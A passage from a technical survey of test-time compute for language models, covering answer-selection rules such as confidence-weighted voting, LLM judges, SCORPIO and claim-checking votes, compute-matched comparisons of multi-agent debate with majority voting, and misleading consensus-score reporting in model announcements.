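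Retrying until an answer passes a unit test eventually stops helping, because the standard for passing is fixed. If a method instead returns the highest-scoring answer, the score needed for selection rises as more answers are sampled, which is how a larger sample can lower accuracy.

One remedy, described by Hariri and colleagues, is to return attempt $i$, with score $s_i$, with probability proportional to $e^{\alpha s_i}$. At $\alpha=0$ this rule picks at random, and for very large $\alpha$ it picks the highest-scoring attempt. The value of $\alpha$ is tuned on held-out data. Another remedy is to add up the scores of all attempts that give the same answer and choose the answer with the highest total. In the example, a typical pool of 80 has 60 right attempts with a total score of 480 and 20 wrong ones with a total of 110, so this method selects the right answer.

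### Weighting the vote by confidence

Adding up scores in this way gives a weighted vote. If attempt $i$ gives answer $a_i$ and has weight $w_i$, the system returns the answer with the largest total

$$V(a)=\sum_{i:\,a_i=a}w_i$$

When all weights are equal, a weighted vote is the same as a plain vote. If all scores are positive, squaring them can change which answer wins a weighted vote, though it doesn't affect a rule that picks the top-scoring attempt. Evaluators should therefore state how they turn scores into weights.

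Weighting votes by confidence often makes little difference. To overturn a three-to-two majority, the two attempts in the minority need an average weight more than 1.5 times that of the other three. Average confidences are usually much closer than that, and incorrect answers can have the higher average. On programming problems that GPT-OSS-120B solved less than 20% of the time, Kong and colleagues found an average confidence of 8.79 for correct programs and 9.03 for incorrect ones.

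DeepConf therefore also filters out attempts with low confidence. Filtering needs no extra model calls, but in the results reported earlier it raised accuracy slightly on some competitions and lowered it on others. The filter will keep a wrong attempt if the model's confidence is high throughout, and it may discard a correct attempt with low confidence.

### Confidence that rises during an attempt

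Consilience is an attempt to fix this failure. Kong and colleagues argue that high confidence means different things at different points in an attempt. Near the end, it suggests that the reasoning has settled on an answer. At the beginning of a hard problem, it may mean that the model has committed to one approach without considering others. Their score rewards the first kind of confidence and penalizes the second:

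$$S=C_{\text{final}}-\alpha\,C_{\text{initial}}$$

In the main version, $C_{\text{initial}}$ and $C_{\text{final}}$ are the average confidences over the first and last 20% of the reasoning. The calculation excludes the opening 5%, where attempts at the same question look alike, and the final write-up, where confidence is high whether or not the answer is right. The penalty $\alpha$ is 3, and the system returns the attempt with the highest $S$.

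Suppose confidence rises from 8 to 10 in one attempt and from 9 to 11 in another. The second has higher confidence throughout, but consilience picks the first, because 10 − 24 = −14 is higher than 11 − 27 = −16. The formula can also favor an attempt in which the model may have been confused from beginning to end. An attempt that rises only from 5 to 6 scores −9 and beats both. Kong and colleagues note that this is why accuracy drops when $\alpha$ is too large.

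LiveCodeBench was split into three equal groups by difficulty to compare consilience with choosing the answer that had the highest average confidence. For GPT-OSS-120B, consilience raised accuracy from 74.9% to 88.6% on the middle group and from 13.4% to 17.2% on the hard group, but lowered it from 100% to 99.1% on the easy group. On problems that the models solved less than 20% of the time, a correct attempt had the higher consilience score in 61–62% of comparisons with an incorrect one, while average confidence did no better than chance.

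When the score also covered the final write-up, GPT-OSS-120B fell to 62.2% on LiveCodeBench, below the 65.7% of a single attempt. With the recommended version, a Qwen3 model scored 52.0% on HMMT, about the same as its 52.6% for a single attempt. None of these figures compares the method with a vote. A vote would be possible on HMMT, where answers are short, but not on programs, since two correct programs rarely have the same text. A rule like consilience is therefore most useful for programming. Scoring adds almost no computation, but the system still has to generate the attempts.

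### Asking a model to score each attempt

In pointwise scoring, a model reads each attempt and rates it, instead of the system using probabilities from the original attempt. This model can be the one that wrote the attempts, and the system can average several ratings of each attempt. Rating $N$ attempts $M$ times each takes $NM$ extra calls, or 384 for 128 attempts rated three times.

A judge that sees one attempt at a time can easily accept the assumption that made the attempt wrong. Buvanesh and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B rate, 20 times, one of the attempts from the last section that answered 576 after assuming that all three numbers were greater than 1. It gave 10 out of 10 in 19 of those ratings.

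Ratings are also coarse, so many attempts tie. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, report that ordinary judges gave the same rating in 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench. Their method uses the judge's probabilities for every possible rating, not just the likeliest one. If $p(g)$ is the probability of rating $g$, the score is

$$R=\sum_{g}p(g)\,g$$

averaged over several criteria and repeated calls. Suppose a judge puts 60% on 18 and 40% on 19 for one attempt, and 60% on 18 and 40% on 16 for another. An ordinary judge would rate both 18, but the expected scores are 18.4 and 17.2. Given a successful and a failed attempt at the same task, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the successful one higher 73.1% of the time with one scoring token and 77.5% with 20. Combining three criteria gave 78.3%.

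The selection gaps in the last section come from a pointwise version of this method. Hariri and colleagues had Qwen3.6 rate each attempt, without a reference answer, on whether it understood the problem, reasoned validly and supported its conclusion. They averaged the three expected scores and returned the attempt with the highest average. The accuracy of the returned answers was still 8 to 16 points below pass@80.

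### Ranking across questions and within one question

The 87.1% reported earlier for this judge is its AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the share of comparisons in which it scored a correct response above a wrong one. The AUC pools responses to all questions, whereas a selection rule compares only attempts at the same question.

A judge can have a high pooled AUC even if it can't distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. For example, a test might have one easy question that the model gets right in 90% of its attempts and one hard question that it gets right in 10%. A judge gives 0.9 to every attempt at the easy question and 0.1 to every attempt at the hard one. If we draw one right and one wrong attempt at random from the whole test, there is an 81% chance that the right one comes from the easy question and the wrong one from the hard question,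 so the judge orders them correctly. There is an 18% chance that both come from the same question and tie, which counts as half. The pooled AUC is therefore 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. But all attempts at the same question get the same score, so selecting by score is no better than picking at random.

The pooled AUCs from Hariri and colleagues also don't track selection accuracy. The AUC was 0.744 on Qwen3.6's own responses and 0.876 on GPT-OSS-20B's, but selection was more accurate for Qwen3.6. Qwen3.6 produced a correct answer more often before selection, and the GPT-OSS AUC combines three effort levels, which may make good and bad responses easier to separate.

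Yue and Qu (2026), in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, measured how well selection rules choose among attempts at the same problem. They sampled 16 attempts at each of 441 hard geometry problems and scored them with a verifier they had trained on labelled examples. The verifier's pooled AUC was 0.819. The table shows how often each of three rules returned the right answer, grouped by how many of the 16 attempts were correct.

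| Correct attempts out of 16 | Random pick | Highest score | Vote weighted by score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3% | 14.8% | 4.9% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 26.6% | 13.5% |
| 3 or more | 45.7% | 67.7% | 75.6% |

(In the last row, the random figure leaves out problems where every attempt was correct.)

The verifier was better than chance in every row, but when only one or two attempts were correct, it usually gave a wrong one the highest score. Voting is also least able to solve these problems. A weighted vote did worse on them than picking the highest-scored attempt, because several mediocre scores for a common wrong answer outweigh one good score for a rare correct answer. With three or more correct attempts, the weighted vote did better. Without labels, a system can't determine which row a question belongs to, so it has to use one rule for all questions.

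### Comparing attempts with one another

A judge that sees two attempts side by side can check where they disagree. Kwok and colleagues rescale the two expected scores to lie between 0 and 1 and convert them into a probability that attempt $i$ is better than attempt $j$:

$$P(i\succ j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_i-R_j)}}$$

This probability lies between 0.27 and 0.73 even when the scores are as far apart as possible, so no single comparison has much effect on the result. The system averages each attempt's probabilities and returns the attempt with the highest average.

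Comparing every pair takes $N(N-1)/2$ calls, or 8,128 for 128 attempts. To reduce this, Kwok and colleagues first arrange the attempts in a random ring and compare neighbours. Each attempt appears once in first position and once in second, which cancels out any bias the judge has toward one position. They then compare the $k$ leaders with each other and with every other attempt. This takes $N+k(N-k)+k(k-1)/2$ comparisons in total, or 630 for 128 attempts with four leaders.

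Comparison fails when both attempts contain the same mistake, because they give the judge no disagreement to examine. Larger groups make this less likely. SCORPIO, the method that Buvanesh and colleagues propose, works as follows:

1. Shuffle the attempts and divide them into groups of four.
2. Have the model rate all four attempts in a group in one call.
3. Shuffle again into new groups and repeat for $M$ rounds.
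4. Average each attempt's ratings and return the attempt with the highest average.

With groups of size $K$, this takes $NM/K$ calls. Three rounds of rating 128 attempts in groups of four take 96 calls, a quarter as many as pointwise scoring, though the judge reads four attempts in each call. On the problem where GPT-OSS-20B had repeatedly given a wrong solution 10 out of 10, the same solution received a 1 or a 2 in 17 of 20 group ratings. In one of those groups, another attempt gave the correct answer, 1/576. The judge compared the two answers and found that the numbers didn't have to be greater than 1.

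Buvanesh and colleagues compared SCORPIO with pointwise scoring and with V1, an earlier method that pairs attempts with similar scores. On competition mathematics and logic puzzles, SCORPIO's best accuracy was 2 to 7 points above that of the better of the two, and it matched that method's best result for 17–41% less money. On programming, all three methods had similar best accuracy. Larger groups were not always better, since groups of eight increased systematic ranking errors on the programming problems.

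These gains are over other ways of judging, not over voting. SCORPIO also stopped improving at an average of 14.3 percentage points below pass@128 across two models and three benchmarks. Larger models can leave a gap too. When Gemini 3.1 Pro judged summaries of eight of its own attempts at each Terminal-Bench 2.1 task, accuracy levelled off about 9 points below pass@8.

### Why more judging stops helping

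To explain the remaining gap, Buvanesh and colleagues split ranking error into two parts. Take one right and one wrong attempt at the same question. Let $Z$ be 1 if the judge scores the wrong attempt at least as high as the right one, and 0 otherwise, and let $p=\mathbb{E}[Z]$ be the probability of this error. Because $Z$ is always 0 or 1, $Z^2=Z$, and so

$$p=\mathbb{E}[Z^2]=\big(\mathbb{E}[Z]\big)^2+\operatorname{Var}(Z)=p^2+p(1-p)$$

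The first term is the squared bias, since a perfect judge would always have $Z=0$ and $p$ is the average distance of $Z$ from 0. The second is the variance, which measures how much the judge's verdict changes from one run to the next. Averaging the sum of the two terms over all pairs of right and wrong attempts gives the expected ranking error.

If the judge orders a pair wrongly 80% of the time, the squared bias is 0.64 and the variance is 0.16. The system could instead have the judge order the pair several times independently and follow the majority verdict. The table shows the effect on this pair and on another that the judge orders wrongly 20% of the time.

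| Judgments | First pair in wrong order | Squared bias, first pair | Variance, first pair | Second pair in wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 0.64 | 0.16 | 20.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 0.80 | 0.09 | 10.4% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 0.89 | 0.05 | 5.8% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 0.96 | 0.02 | 2.0% |

Repetition makes the judge more consistent on both pairs, so it becomes almost certain to be wrong about the first and right about the second. Its average error over the two stays at 50%. Averaging scores, as SCORPIO does, has a similar effect. Each attempt's average settles near its long-run value, so a wrong attempt ranks first if its long-run value is higher.

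Repeated judging therefore helps at first by correcting pairs like the second, but pairs like the first limit how much it can help. The measurements fit this account. Between 10 and 20 rounds of SCORPIO, variance fell by 19–28%, while squared bias changed by at most 8%. After 20 rounds, squared bias made up 66–87% of the ranking error. Buvanesh and colleagues extrapolate the trend in variance to estimate that this share would reach 91–99% with unlimited rounds.

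That estimate is a poor measure of how good the judge is. With enough independent judgments, almost every pair settles into a fixed order with no variance, so squared bias makes up nearly all of the remaining error for any judge. The amount of remaining error is a better measure. When Qwen3.5-4B judged its own attempts for 20 rounds, the ranking error was 0.17 on HMMT and 0.23 on programming. With GPT-OSS-20B judging the same attempts, the error fell to 0.07 and 0.13, and the accuracy of the returned answers rose from 67.6% to 75.0% on HMMT and from 57.0% to 71.6% on programming.

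Switching to a different judge can thus bring improvements that repeating the same judge can't. Some of this improvement probably comes from GPT-OSS-20B being the stronger model, but judges of similar quality also make different mistakes. Gemma-4-E4B had about the same squared bias as Qwen3.5-4B on programming, yet the two disagreed on 13.9% of pairs. A combination of judges might therefore do better than either alone if the system could weight them without labels.

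### How much of the gap a rule recovers

A gain of five points over a vote is impressive if perfect selection would add six, and modest if it would add 30. Conversion efficiency takes this into account. It is the share of the gap between voting and pass@k that a rule recovers:

$$\eta=\frac{A_{\text{rule}}-A_{\text{vote}}}{\text{pass@}k-A_{\text{vote}}}$$

Here $A$ is the accuracy of the returned answers, and all three quantities come from the same pool. A rule that matches the vote has an efficiency of 0%, and one that always picks a correct attempt when the pool contains one has an efficiency of 100%. The efficiency is negative if the rule does worse than the vote. Yue and Qu call this efficiency the realization ratio. On 184 geometry problems that an existing solver could handle, voting over 16 attempts scored 42.93%, their weighted vote scored 53.44% and pass@16 was 79.35%. The weighted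 vote's efficiency is therefore 10.51/36.42, or about 29%.

The table also includes their 441 harder problems and the log-probability results from Hariri and colleagues. All figures are accuracies in percent, except the efficiencies, which we calculated from the published accuracies.

| Rule and problems | Vote | Rule | pass@k | Conversion efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted vote, easier geometry | 42.93 | 53.44 | 79.35 | 29% |
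| Highest verifier score, easier geometry | 42.93 | 52.17 | 79.35 | 25% |
| Weighted vote, harder geometry | 33.56 | 37.99 | 68.93 | 13% |
| Highest verifier score, harder geometry | 33.56 | 36.51 | 68.93 | 8% |
| Highest sequence log-probability, competitions | 78.33 | 77.50 | 91.67 | −6% |
| Highest mean log-probability, competitions | 78.33 | 65.83 | 91.67 | −94% |

Even the trained verifier left most of the gap unclosed on both sets of geometry problems. On the harder set, doubling the pool from 8 attempts to 16 raised pass@k by 8.6 points but the weighted vote's accuracy by only 0.1. Efficiencies are unreliable when the gap is small. In the competition rows, the gap is 16 problems, so one problem changes the efficiency by about 6 percentage points.

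Some newer rules beat a plain vote without using a trained verifier. *Claim-Level Reliability Assessment for Efficient Test-Time Reasoning* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents one such rule, CLR, which has the model end each attempt with five claims on which the answer depends. In a second call, the same model gets only the question and the claims, and tries to refute each claim. If a share $s$ of the claims survives, the attempt gets a weight of $s^5$ in the vote.

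Suppose three attempts at the pencil question answer 69 and two answer 9. A plain vote returns 69. If the model refutes one claim in each of the three wrong attempts, such as "the teacher hands out 15 pencils", each gets a weight of 0.8⁵ = 0.33, for a total of 0.98. The two correct attempts total 2, so the weighted vote returns 9. If the weight were the plain share $s$, the wrong attempts would total 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 and the vote would still return 69.

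Xu and colleagues compared CLR, using 32 attempts and 32 checks, with a plain vote over 64 attempts, so both methods made the same number of calls. Across four models and four sets of competition problems, CLR was more accurate in 14 of 16 settings, equal in one and less accurate in one. The differences ranged from −0.4 to +12.1 points, with a median of about 3. Gemma-4-12B gained the most, but it also used 22–48% more tokens with CLR than with the vote. GPT-OSS-20B used 36–40% fewer tokens with CLR, and its accuracy changed by −0.4 to +4.7 points.

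The GPT-OSS-20B results separate the effect of weighting the votes from the effect of the new prompt, which asks for claims. The prompt lowered the accuracy of single attempts by 0.7 to 4.6 points, but a weighted vote over the resulting 32 attempts was 4.5 to 7.0 points more accurate than a plain vote over them. When the plain vote was wrong but the pool contained a right answer, CLR chose a right answer about 37% of the time. This "rescue rate" is an upper limit on conversion efficiency, which also subtracts the right votes that a rule overturns.

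Like other forms of self-scoring, CLR can fail by missing a false claim that the model believes or by rejecting a true one. It also helps less when voting is already accurate. Qwen3.5-27B, the most accurate model in the comparison, gained between 0 and 2.6 points. On HMMT 2025, where voting already solved 28 of the 30 problems, its gain of 1.7 points is half a problem.

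## Comparing strategies at equal cost

Almost any procedure that calls a model several times will beat a single answer, and even a plain vote over several attempts usually does. To show that a more elaborate method is worth using, an evaluator has to compare it with a plain vote that uses the same amount of compute.

Multi-agent debate is the best-studied case. Several copies of a model answer a question independently, read one another's answers and answer again. Yilun Du and colleagues introduced the method in a 2023 paper and compared it with a vote over three answers on 100 GSM8K questions. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on all 1,319 test questions, with the same prompts, three copies of GPT-3.5 and two rounds of debate. The table gives accuracy in percent.

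| Responses per question | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (single answer) | 76.7 | – |
| 3 | 82.5 | – |
| 6 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| 9 | 88.2 | 83.0 |

Two rounds of debate score 6.3 points higher than a single answer and 0.5 points higher than a vote of three, but 5.2 points lower than a vote of nine. On this test set, 0.5 points is about 7 questions and 5.2 points is about 69.

The votes of three and nine are both reasonable baselines for debate. Debate starts from three independent answers, so comparing it with a vote of three shows how much the six later responses added. Using six more independent attempts instead, for a vote of nine, added 5.7 points. Someone deciding whether to use debate needs to compare it with the vote of nine.

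Huang and colleagues conclude that debate is mostly another way to find agreement among attempts, in which the model itself judges which answer has the most support. Comparing the methods at nine responses each still gives debate more compute, because the model must also read earlier answers to produce debate's last six responses.

### What to count

Hariri and colleagues divide the cost of answering a question into four parts, all in the same unit, such as tokens or dollars:

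$$C_{\text{total}} = C_{\text{gen}} + C_{\text{signal}} + C_{\text{control}} + C_{\text{decision}}$$

$C_{\text{gen}}$ is the cost of generating attempts, $C_{\text{signal}}$ of scoring them, $C_{\text{control}}$ of deciding whether to continue, and $C_{\text{decision}}$ of choosing the final answer. In practice, the items that evaluators are most likely to miss are these:

- Text that the model reads again. A debating agent reads its peers' answers in every round, and a judge reads every attempt it scores.
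- The judge's own output, which can be as long as the attempt if the judge reasons before giving a score.
- Warm-up attempts, such as the 16 that DeepConf uses to set its threshold.
- Discarded work, such as attempts that the system cut off or could not read.

Tuning happens only once, so the compute it uses should be reported separately. It can still use a lot, especially if every trial setting requires a full debate.

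Latency, the time a user waits for an answer, should also be kept separate from the token count. Nine independent attempts can run at the same time on enough hardware, while each round of a debate can start only after the previous one ends. Two methods that use the same number of tokens can therefore take very different amounts of time. Hariri and colleagues also keep throughput and peak memory separate, since neither can be added to a token count.

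Token use also has to be measured, because the same number of samples can require very different numbers of tokens. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, Balachandran, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran nine models five times on each question. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored within three points of each other, but R1 used at least five times as many tokens. Token use also varied between runs of the same model on the same question, even when every answer was correct.

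#### Eight samples at twice the price

Suppose two methods each sample eight 1,000-token attempts at a 200-token question. The first method takes a plurality vote. The second has the model judge each attempt separately, which means reading the question and the attempt (1,200 tokens) and writing an 800-token assessment. Providers usually charge less for reading than for writing, so let a written token cost 1 unit and a read token 0.2.

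| Cost in units | Vote over 8 | Judge over 8 | Vote over 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the question | 320 | 320 | 640 |
| Writing the attempts | 8,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
| Judge's reading | 0 | 1,920 | 0 |
| Judge's writing | 0 | 6,400 | 0 |
| Total | 8,320 | 16,640 | 16,640 |

Using a judge on eight attempts doubles the compute, so the fair baseline is a vote over 16 attempts. Suppose the vote scores 70% with eight attempts and 74% with 16, and the judge scores 73%. The judge is then three points better than the vote with the same number of attempts, but one point worse with the same compute. If the vote levels off and scores only 71% with 16 attempts, the judge scores higher in both comparisons.

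Comparing strategies at a single budget can therefore mislead, and Hariri and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against total cost. Their own plots of voting and judge selection put the number of attempts on the horizontal axis and, as they state in the caption, leave out the judge's computation. The plots are good evidence about selection gaps, but readers can't use them to decide whether the judge is worth the extra computation.

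### Debate at matched cost since 2023

The largest recent test, *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026), covers 23 open-weight models with 0.6 billion to 109 billion parameters. It compares three agents running for three rounds against a vote over nine independent attempts by the same model. Each task had 100 questions, and the table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Task | Single answer | Debate | Vote over 9 |
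|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| CommonSenseQA | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |

Debate and voting were statistically indistinguishable on the first three tasks, and voting was more accurate on CommonSenseQA. During debate, agents changed wrong answers to right ones in 7.6% of cases and right answers to wrong ones in 4.0%, but voting over the same number of independent responses worked at least as well. Almost all of the benefit of debate came from the first exchange of answers, so the third round used more compute for little gain.

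How these debates compare with the vote depends heavily on the measure used. Debate generated 1.06 times as many tokens as the vote, processed 3.4 times as many in total and took 1.6 times as long. If an input token costs a fifth as much as an output token and the vote's prompts are short enough to ignore, debate costs about 1.06 + 2.34/5 = 1.5 times as much, a difference that counting only generated tokens would mostly hide.

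Debate transcripts can also exceed the model's context window, the amount of text it can handle at once. In one set of comparisons by Ferreira and colleagues, this made debate look 1.8 points worse than voting. The gap disappeared when they reran the affected cases with a larger window.

#### When reading leaves less room to think

Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, model this problem directly. Each agent has a window of $W$ tokens for both reading and writing. If the question and fixed instructions take $q$ tokens, each peer's message takes $m$ and there are $n$ agents, the room left for reasoning is

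$$g = W - q - (n-1)m$$

An independent attempt reads no messages, so it has $g_{\text{vote}} = W - q$. Let $p_{\max}$ be a single agent's accuracy with unlimited room, and $\phi(g)$ the fraction of that accuracy it reaches with $g$ tokens. Debate can beat a vote among the same number of agents only if reading raises $p_{\max}$ by some amount $\Delta p$ large enough to make up for the lost room:

$$\Delta p\,\phi(g) > p_{\max}\big(\phi(g_{\text{vote}}) - \phi(g)\big)$$

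Suppose four agents each have a 2,000-token window, the question and instructions take 200 tokens, and each message takes 300. A debating agent has 900 tokens left after reading the other three agents' messages, while an independent agent has 1,800. Suppose also that $p_{\max}$ is 80% and $\phi(g) = g^2/(g^2 + 600^2)$, an S-shaped curve of the kind that best fitted their measurements. The independent agent then reaches 72% accuracy, and the debating agent reaches 55% before any benefit from the messages. To match the independent agent, reading the messages would have to raise $p_{\max}$ by 24 points, to 104%, which is impossible. With an 8,000-token window, a rise of 0.13 points would be enough.

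Nguyen and colleagues tested five open models of 3 to 12 billion parameters on four benchmarks, with many window sizes and numbers of agents. Voting matched or beat debate in 93% of 980 settings. It was significantly better in 57% and significantly worse in 0.5%. As the formula predicts, the average margin shrank as the window grew, from 42 points at 1,200 tokens to less than one point by 6,000.

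The 93% figure is therefore largely due to very small windows, which few current systems have. With a large window, reading costs money but hardly limits reasoning, and the argument against debate is that it usually adds no benefit. Nguyen and colleagues found no reliable rise in $p_{\max}$ from reading a peer's answer.

#### One agent against several

A comparison between methods that use different numbers of tokens is still informative when the method using fewer tokens is more accurate. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compares debate with isolated self-correction, in which agents revise without seeing one another's work, and with one longer answer from a single agent. These are the results on MMLU-Hard, with tokens in brackets.

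| Model | Single answer | One longer answer | Isolated self-correction | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 57.3% (253) | 66.7% (619) | 66.7% (6,170) | 60.7% (17,401) |
| Ministral | 53.7% (786) | 70.0% (1,536) | 65.3% (12,831) | 62.0% (28,631) |
| Llama | 46.0% (290) | 46.7% (1,408) | 47.7% (7,009) | 45.0% (18,723) |

Debate used 13 to 28 times as many tokens as the longer answer and was less accurate with all three models. The prompt for the longer answer also asked the model to try several approaches and check its work, so length may not explain the whole gain. The result reversed for Qwen on GSM-Hard, a set of harder arithmetic problems, where it scored 43.5% with a longer answer and 58.8% with debate. Isolated self-correction reached 61.0% on the same problems with less than a third of debate's tokens.

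Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, matched a narrower quantity, the tokens a model spends on reasoning before it answers. On questions that require linking several facts, they gave one agent the whole budget or split it among agents in five designs, including debate and a chain of agents that each handle one step. With 500 tokens, one agent averaged 39.0%, debate 38.0% and the chain 37.6%. At every budget above 100 tokens, the single agent was best or statistically tied for best. The budget excludes prompts and messages, which should favour the multi-agent designs and therefore strengthens the result for the single agent.

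They explain it with the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. If $Y$ is the correct answer, $C$ is everything a single agent can see and $M$ is a set of messages computed from $C$, then

$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A message can lose information about the answer but can't add any. The theorem applies to an ideal reader, though, and real models overlook things in long or noisy texts. Tran and Kiela accept that a good division of labour could then win, because an agent may do better with a clear summary than with the full material.

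They also found that the requested budget is an unreliable measure of how much a method actually uses. A single Gemini 2.5 agent's visible reasoning levelled off well below the set limit. Multi-agent designs produced more visible reasoning under the same nominal limit because they made several calls. An evaluator should therefore match methods on actual use.

### Where debate does win

Debate has won some comparisons at similar budgets, usually by a little. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), which holds methods to the same budget ceiling, debate slightly beat voting on average, with many of its wins offset by losses. Four of Tran and Kiela's five multi-agent designs did better than a single agent at the smallest budget, 100 tokens, where debate averaged 37.0% and the single agent 29.0%. However, a budget that small produces almost no useful reasoning,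 and the agents' messages, which the budget doesn't count, may have contributed to the gains.

Teams of different models seem more promising, because a model can learn from another that makes different mistakes. *HCP-MAD* (2026) describes such a system, which scored 54.04% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Replacing its final stage with a simple vote by independent agents lowered the score to 52.53%. Those percentages match 107 and 104 correct answers out of the 198 questions in GPQA's Diamond subset, so the difference is probably three questions.

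Ferreira and colleagues tested mixed teams on a larger scale. Across 80 teams of three models, debate scored 88.4% and a vote over nine answers from the same models scored 89.4%. Debate significantly outperformed voting in only one setup, by 2.8 points on MMLU, where the team had four different models and a second copy of the weakest. This may be because the weakest model gets two of the five votes, whereas in a debate its copies can revise their answers after reading a better one. But with five kinds of team and four tasks, one such result could easily be chance.

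Nguyen and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Wunderlich and colleagues, which found that communication helped when each agent had its own context. Most of the tests used small models, so stronger models could still show larger gains. For now, a claim that debate helps needs a comparison with voting by the same mix of models at equal cost.

### Same answers or separate systems

Strategies can be compared in two ways. In a shared-pool comparison, every selection rule receives the same stored attempts. In an end-to-end comparison, each method generates its own attempts, applies its own stopping rule and returns an answer.

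When two selection rules choose from the same pool of attempts, any difference in their accuracy comes from the rules. Sharing the pool also removes much of the noise, since neither rule can receive a better set of attempts by chance. Hariri and colleagues add that if the rules use different scores and also combine them differently, the comparison measures both changes together. To test the combining step alone, the evaluator has to hold the scores fixed too.

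Comparing methods on a shared pool of attempts can't show whether a method is worth the computation it uses. The computation used for scoring might have improved accuracy more if it had gone to extra attempts, and a rule that receives the whole pool saves nothing by stopping early. A shared pool also can't show the effect of a method that changes the attempts themselves, as debate does after its first round.

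An end-to-end comparison measures the accuracy a user gets and the price they pay for it. But if the new system does better, the comparison doesn't show whether the cause is its prompt, its selection rule or its stopping rule.

Xu and colleagues tested CLR, the claim-checking vote from the last section, in both ways. The table shows GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy, in percent, with CLR, with a plain vote over the same 32 attempts, and with a vote over 64 separate attempts, which takes as many model calls as CLR.

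| Competition | CLR | Vote, same 32 attempts | Gain | Vote, 64 attempts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT 2025 | 79.58 | 75.10 | +4.48 | 80.00 | −0.42 |
| HMMT 2026 | 73.48 | 66.47 | +7.01 | 72.73 | +0.75 |
| CMIMC 2025 | 82.19 | 77.19 | +5.00 | 77.50 | +4.69 |
| Apex shortlist | 24.22 | 17.93 | +6.29 | 20.83 | +3.39 |

On HMMT 2025, checking claims clearly improves the choice among 32 attempts, but the complete CLR method does no better than a plain vote over more attempts. Reporting only the first result would make CLR look much more useful on that competition than it is.

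Here too, the methods made the same number of calls but used different numbers of tokens. CLR used fewer, so a vote with the same tokens would have had about 40 attempts instead of 64. With Gemma-4-12B, CLR used more, enough for a vote with 78 to 95 attempts. The curves for CLR and voting sometimes cross in the plots of accuracy against tokens, so the better method can depend on the token budget.

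### Is a plain vote still hard to beat?

The most cited case for voting is the 2025 study by Wang and colleagues. They compared voting with other methods that need no trained verifier, including choosing the best-rated attempt, repeated revision, and mixture of agents, which combines several answers into a new one. They tested five general-purpose models and several early reasoning models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and programming.

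Almost every other method did worse than voting for two of the reasoning models, the distilled versions of DeepSeek R1 with 32 and 70 billion parameters. General-purpose models gained more from elaborate methods, which occasionally beat voting. But even with 256 attempts per question, Llama-3.3-70B could not match the version of Llama 70B trained on R1's reasoning.

Wang and colleagues ran the most expensive methods, including sequential revision, only once, and they warn that those curves may be volatile. One of their benchmarks, AIME 2024, has 30 problems, so a single problem changes accuracy by 3.3 percentage points. The models they tested are also nearly two years old.

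CLR is the clearest later challenge, because it also uses no trained verifier. With GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-27B, it generated fewer tokens than the 64-attempt vote in all 12 combinations of model and competition. It was more accurate in ten of them, equal in one and slightly worse in one. The competitions are small, and the 12 comparisons are not independent because the models were tested on the same problems. They are still better evidence than an accuracy gain at an equal number of samples, because CLR was usually more accurate while generating fewer tokens.

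CLR is a weighted vote, so its results support pooling many independent attempts, but they also show that an unweighted count can waste information. A plain vote remains the right baseline for any new method because it takes little compute, needs no labels, and was not beaten by most of the alternatives tested in 2025.

### Consensus scores in model announcements

Unequal sampling can also distort comparisons between models. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (19 February 2025) reported a score of 93.3% on AIME 2025 for Grok 3's reasoning mode. It labels this score "cons@64", short for consensus at 64, which means a plurality vote over 64 attempts.

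The disputed chart compared Grok 3's consensus score with rivals' single-answer scores. According to LatestLY's *Grok 3 Benchmarks Misleading*, an OpenAI employee objected that xAI had left out the 64-attempt score of OpenAI's o3-mini-high. A TechCrunch report reposted by Kowatek adds that both Grok 3 reasoning models scored below o3-mini-high with one attempt each.

Igor Babuschkin of xAI replied that the company had used the same method as OpenAI. OpenAI had published similar charts, but according to TechCrunch, they compared OpenAI's own models with one another. xAI disclosed the vote in its text, and 93.3% is a legitimate score for a system that makes 64 attempts, but it can't show that Grok 3 is better than a model that made only one attempt.

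Some later announcements made the difference easier to see. xAI named the multi-agent version of Grok 4 "Grok 4 Heavy" and reported its scores separately. Scientific American reported that the regular version cost $30 a month and the package with multiple agents cost $300. Readers can tell from the separate name that the two systems differ in cost, but not how many attempts either one makes.

Scores taken from other companies are harder to interpret. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *The table was honest* quotes a footnote from xAI's 2026 launch table for Grok 4.6, which describes rivals' scores as "the best of self-reported or publicly available results". Choosing the best available figure favors the rivals, but those figures may come from different numbers of attempts. Effort labels such as "High" don't show how many attempts were made, since a model can work harder by writing one longer answer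 or by sampling several. A comparison table should list the number of attempts, the selection rule and the average cost per question beside each score.

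## Weak prompts, failed answer extraction and cut-off reasoning

Even when a method uses the same amount of compute as its baseline, it can look good because the baseline was set up badly. A vague first prompt, an answer that the scoring program can't read or a token limit that cuts off the reasoning will make the first attempt score too low. If the second attempt happens to fix that fault, the gain looks like better reasoning.

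### Requirements that only the feedback prompt contains

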